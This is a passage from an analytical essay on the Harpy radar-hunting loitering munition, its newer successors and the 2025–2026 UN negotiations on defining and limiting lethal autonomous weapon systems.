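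The ICRC's proposals would restrict Harpy but probably not ban it. The weapon targets objects, and it compares signals with a list by fixed rules, so it lacks the opacity that the ICRC fears in machine learning. The ban on unpredictable use would still apply if a crew could not predict what a particular signal library would match in a particular place. The restrictions would allow Harpy to be used against military radars in empty country or at sea, with supervision wherever feasible, but not to search a populated district for whatever transmits.

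### Whether existing law already does this

Opponents of a new treaty reply that the law already imposes these limits, case by case. In March 2013 the British foreign office minister Alistair Burt, whom the organisation Article 36 quotes, told parliament that humanitarian law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires states that have joined the protocol to review every new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use. The organisation takes its name from this provision. After a proper review of Harpy, a state could restrict its library and forbid its use near towns without a new treaty.

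The ICRC accepts much of this. It writes that a rigorous review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it proposes. Among the experts whose discussions Boulanin and colleagues report, some thought better technology would eventually solve the legal problems and others thought the law itself limits autonomy, but both groups expected users to control how and where a weapon operates and how people interact with it.

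Supporters of a treaty argue that each state reviews weapons under its own reading of the law, and these readings differ. The advocacy group Article 36 points out that a review cannot enforce a duty of human control if the law does not clearly contain one. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results. Britain, for example, does not publish its reviews. Israel, which makes the Harpy, and India and Turkey, which bought it, have not joined Additional Protocol I, so the protocol does not oblige them to review their weapons, though they may do so anyway.

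This reply is strongest for limits that would add a definite restriction to existing law. The law permits an attack expected to cause some civilian harm if the harm is not excessive, so the ICRC's condition that no civilians or civilian objects be present would go well beyond it. The condition would protect civilians better, but governments have a reason to resist it if they value strikes that it would prohibit and that are lawful today, such as one on a missile radar near an empty barn.

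The reply is weaker for time and area. A rule that commanders must limit a search enough to meet their legal obligations largely repeats those obligations, and a government that now considers a nine-hour search lawful could keep doing so. States have set more precise limits before. In 1907 they agreed that unanchored contact mines at sea must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, each contains fewer than ten submunitions. Both numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector can check a weapon against them.

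## Whether newer weapons loosen the limits, and what states have agreed

A careful crew can keep Harpy within limits on target type, time and area, but nobody can supervise it in its advertised mode. Critics say newer weapons loosen these limits. A newer weapon may be more limited than Harpy in one respect and less limited in another, so the claim has to be checked separately for each limit, starting with IAI's later models.

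### Harpy's successors

Harop, which IAI developed in the 2000s, carries a camera and sends video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the dive. This puts a person back in charge of the strike, although according to some descriptions Harop also has a radar-homing mode that needs no operator. The camera widens the choice of targets, because the operator can aim at anything visible on the screen. In April 2016 a Harop reportedly hit a bus taking Armenian volunteers to Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people. Harop's operator could look at the bus before striking it, but the ICRC's rules would keep an autonomous weapon from attacking a bus, because a bus becomes a military objective only through its use.

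Harpy NG, which IAI presented in 2016, again hunts radars without an operator. According to StrategyPage, it can fly for nine hours, and its receiver reportedly covers a wider band of frequencies, extending lower than the original's. Many long-range air-traffic radars transmit at low frequencies, so the choice of signals for the library becomes more important. The longer flight also raises the expected number of unintended emitters. With the invented figures used earlier, that number would be 0.22 for a nine-hour search of 2,000 square kilometres, more than double the figure for 2.7 hours.

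The Mini Harpy, from 2019, combines a radar receiver with a camera and flies for only about two hours. Kayser reported that the camera lets an operator supervise the attack. But the weapon can also use the camera to find the antenna of a radar that has been switched off, so an enemy crew can no longer save itself by switching off its radar.

| Model, compared with Harpy | Target type | Time in the air | Supervision |
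|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | Looser: anything the camera shows | Similar | Tighter: an operator approves the strike |
| Harpy NG | Slightly looser: more radar frequencies | Looser: up to nine hours | Unchanged |
| Mini Harpy | Looser: radars and what the camera shows | Tighter: about two hours | Tighter, unless the crew uses IAI's fully autonomous option |

Cameras let newer weapons in the Harpy family attack a wider range of targets, but also brought back a human operator to choose them. Critics fear that image-recognition software will later replace the operator, and that the weapon will then select from that wider range without human control.

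### What the catalogue of 24 weapons shows

Bode and Watts looked for this trend across loitering munitions as a class. They used public sources to catalogue the automated functions of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired, and studied how armed forces used them in Libya, in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and in Ukraine from 2022. They published the study in collaboration with Article 36 and recommend a binding treaty, so they are not neutral about policy.

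The change is clearest in target type. The earliest loitering munitions mainly targeted radars. In a summary for the ICRC's law blog, Bode and Watts report that 14 of the 24 systems have target profiles for attacking people and that makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. They add that Russia's Lancet-3 can attack various kinds of object, some of which may not be military objectives by nature.

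Their evidence that limits on time and area have loosened is weaker. They write that forces have used loitering munitions over wider areas and for longer, but the anti-personnel models they describe stay up for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A munition that can fly only 5 kilometres from its launcher can reach at most 79 square kilometres. These flight times and ranges are long for an infantry weapon but shorter than those IAI advertises for Harpy, so many of the newer weapons are more limited in time and area than Harpy is.

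The study's main contrary evidence is that makers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, watch the flight over a datalink and call off the attack if circumstances change. A munition that a soldier aims at another soldier through a camera does not select its own target, though it may be objectionable for other reasons. In 2023 Bode and Watts thought that loitering munitions, as a class, did not appear to be in use as autonomous weapons. The 14 anti-personnel models therefore show which targets would be at risk if armies removed the operator, but they are not evidence that any army has done so.

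Bode and Watts give two reasons why the operator may offer less protection than manufacturers suggest in their brochures. An operator under pressure may approve whatever the software proposes, or may see too little of the surroundings to doubt it. Some weapons also seem to have an unused ability to attack without approval. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". An army losing its datalinks to jamming would have a strong reason to use such a mode.

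How often any of this happens is unknown. Bode and Watts acknowledge that gaps in the public data have a "fundamental impact" on what anyone can learn about the quality of human control. Much of their information comes from manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in promoting the weapons. They found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 weapons, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

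### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described fighting a year earlier in which forces allied to the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

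The panel described the Kargu-2 as programmed so that it could attack without a link, but did not identify a strike it had carried out in that mode or anyone killed by such a strike. The panel's sentence about the convoys also covered ordinary armed drones, so the reader cannot tell which weapon hit what. Many news outlets nevertheless reported that, for the first time, a machine had decided by itself to kill someone.

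STM denied the account and, according to Bode and Watts, maintained that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions. But before the panel's report appeared, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning algorithms. IAI had similarly promoted Harpy's autonomy to buyers and denied it to a researcher. Both companies' denials are weak evidence, but advertising an autonomous mode does not show that anyone used it. The Libyan case is good evidence that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was on a battlefield, but it does not reliably show what the weapon did there.

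### Image recognition since 2025

Much of the artificial intelligence in drones used in Ukraine has a more limited role. A pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. A human is still in the loop because the pilot chose that vehicle, just as a HARM pilot chooses a radar.

Makers' descriptions of more capable weapons can be hard to interpret. The German company Helsing announced in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 of its HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine. Helsing says that the HX-2 can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. If "re-identify" means finding again a target that an operator has already picked, the two statements are compatible. If the drone can find a new target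 after losing its link, nobody can approve or stop an attack on that target.

The strongest public allegation from 2025 concerns a Russian drone, the V2U. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate reported that the V2U could use artificial intelligence to search for and select targets by itself, and that it carried a small computer built around an Nvidia module. The directorate had hardware to examine, so its report is better evidence than an advertisement. But the directorate belongs to one of the warring parties, and finding a computer that can recognise a truck does not establish whether software or a person chose the trucks that V2Us have hit.

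If the allegation is right, the V2U loosens the limit on target type far more than any change to Harpy's receiver, because many trucks, unlike military radars, are military objectives only while an army is using them.

### Does practice lower the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of adding sensors and automation to loitering munitions have set precedents for how much human control is acceptable, and that nobody has openly acknowledged or examined these precedents. They believe human control over particular strikes may already be more nominal than meaningful.

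People who cite Harpy against new rules also think that precedent is powerful, but they infer from its long use that states have accepted this kind of autonomy. Bode and Watts infer that use changes expectations before anyone has debated them, and conclude that states should make law before practice settles the question. Their argument avoids the difficulty about silence and customary law because it concerns social norms, and an army can get used to something without its government accepting it as law.

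But a claim about norms needs evidence of what soldiers and officials consider proper, and a list of technical features provides little of it. Bode and Watts also recommend that states "affirm, retain, and strengthen" the current standard, which they describe as real-time, direct human assessment of specific targets. If that is still the standard, practice has not yet replaced it. Their evidence better supports a warning that this could happen than a finding that it already has.

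### The draft definition, and whether it covers Harpy

In 2023 the parties to the CCW instructed a group of government experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it repeatedly over the next three years.

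The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of 18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet the definition if an operator sets the target parameters, or if it destroys objects and kills no one. Harpy's signal library and its use against radars would therefore not exclude it.

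By the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the definition also excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Read loosely, this could have exempted Harpy, since a crew might call all the enemy radars in a district a group. The chair ruled out that reading on the last day. According to the UN's machine-generated transcript, he explained that the phrase means a group that the personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system picks objects within it, the definition still covers the system. He added that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function.

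Nobody named Harpy in that exchange, but the consequence is fairly clear. A crew that sends Harpy to attack any listed radar in a district has specified a class, so the definition covers it. A HARM pilot has picked one radar, so the missile is outside. This is the same line that Scharre and Horowitz drew in 2015. Two uses of Harpy are harder to classify:

- If the crew launches several Harpys at one identified battery with three radars, the battery might count as a particular formation, and the exclusion might apply.
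- If an operator designates each target over a datalink, the exclusion seems to apply to the attack, yet the weapon keeps the capability on which the definition depends.

Governments argued about the wording because it determines which of their weapons any future rules would cover. In the opening debate, transcribed in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United States wanted to limit the definition to systems that engage a target "with lethal force". France objected that humanitarian law contains no definition of lethality. The group also considered, but did not adopt, proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A definition limited to weapons designed mainly to kill people might have excluded Harpy, since IAI designed it to destroy equipment.

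States have not decided whether to exclude existing weapons. The December draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" at a later stage. Italy proposed postponing such exclusions until states negotiate an instrument. Türkiye, which owns Harpys and is home to the maker of Kargu-2, insisted on keeping the exclusion for targets that personnel determine. Neither country asked in that debate to exempt a named weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2025) had urged states to keep the definition broad, and the chair's reading gave the campaign most of what it wanted on this point.

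### The limits in the draft

The December draft contains most of the limits that the ICRC and Article 36 proposed, though in a weaker form. It would ban the use of systems whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. For other systems, it lists measures that states "should" take:

- restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
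- keep the system within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects";
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.

Harpy could satisfy all four. Each munition strikes at most once, the crew sets the patrol area, its signal library is fixed before launch, and it destroys itself after an unsuccessful search. Because of the words "and/or", self-destruction is sufficient on its own under the draft, whereas the ICRC would accept it in place of supervision only where supervision is not feasible. The draft sets no maximum duration or area. It refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control", and governments disagree about what the chosen phrase adds to existing law.

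The text lost some of its limits during 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC objected that the July version no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. It said the December draft had included this restriction, although that draft's term, "military objects", is looser and could include a requisitioned civilian truck. The ICRC also wanted a ban on systems that target people, which the July version did not include.

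Restoring the restriction would make almost no difference to Harpy, because military radars are military objectives by nature, but it would matter much more for a drone that recognises trucks. Omitting it therefore mainly loosens the limits on the newer weapons that worry the critics, and Harpy's record against radars is no evidence that those weapons would be safe.

More cuts followed at the final session. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph about manufacturing and transferring systems that users cannot operate lawfully, because some delegations objected to its treaty-like language. According to UN transcripts, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward.

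The group adopted its report by consensus the next night, after stopping the clock to finish, but governments still disagreed about what they had adopted. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record that the text creates no new legal obligations, that its references to control set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Earlier in the week, it had also argued that most of the obligations under discussion did not meet the tests for customary law. Harpy's record fails those tests too, so thirty years of sales do not amount to legal acceptance of autonomy. Nor does a single consensus report, qualified by reservations, amount to legal acceptance of limits on it.

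### The November 2026 Review Conference

By early September, 76 states were ready to use the text as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's monitoring project. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or 55 per cent of its 128 members. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can stop the majority from starting negotiations.

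Russia had already explained its objection at the preparatory meeting in September. According to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. He also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing and that states should now negotiate a protocol.

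The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that states pledged to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The result sounds firmer in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), which quotes the conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, as saying that the parties had agreed to start drafting an instrument. Under either description, the text could still end up as voluntary guidance.

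About 100 countries had backed binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters at the midpoint of the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research counts 130, but that includes every state that has expressed general support since its monitoring began. Israel's opposition bears directly on Harpy, because a binding instrument based on the September definition could restrict the weapon, which an Israeli state-owned company still sells.

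While talks were under way on 18 November, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged governments to act at once so that people keep real control over decisions to use force. In August, the ICRC had told governments that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027, even without the restrictions it wanted to add. The conference did not mandate those negotiations. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

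Some observers and former military officers now want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW, so that no single government could block a text. States concluded the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions that way. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind Harpy's maker unless Israel joined.
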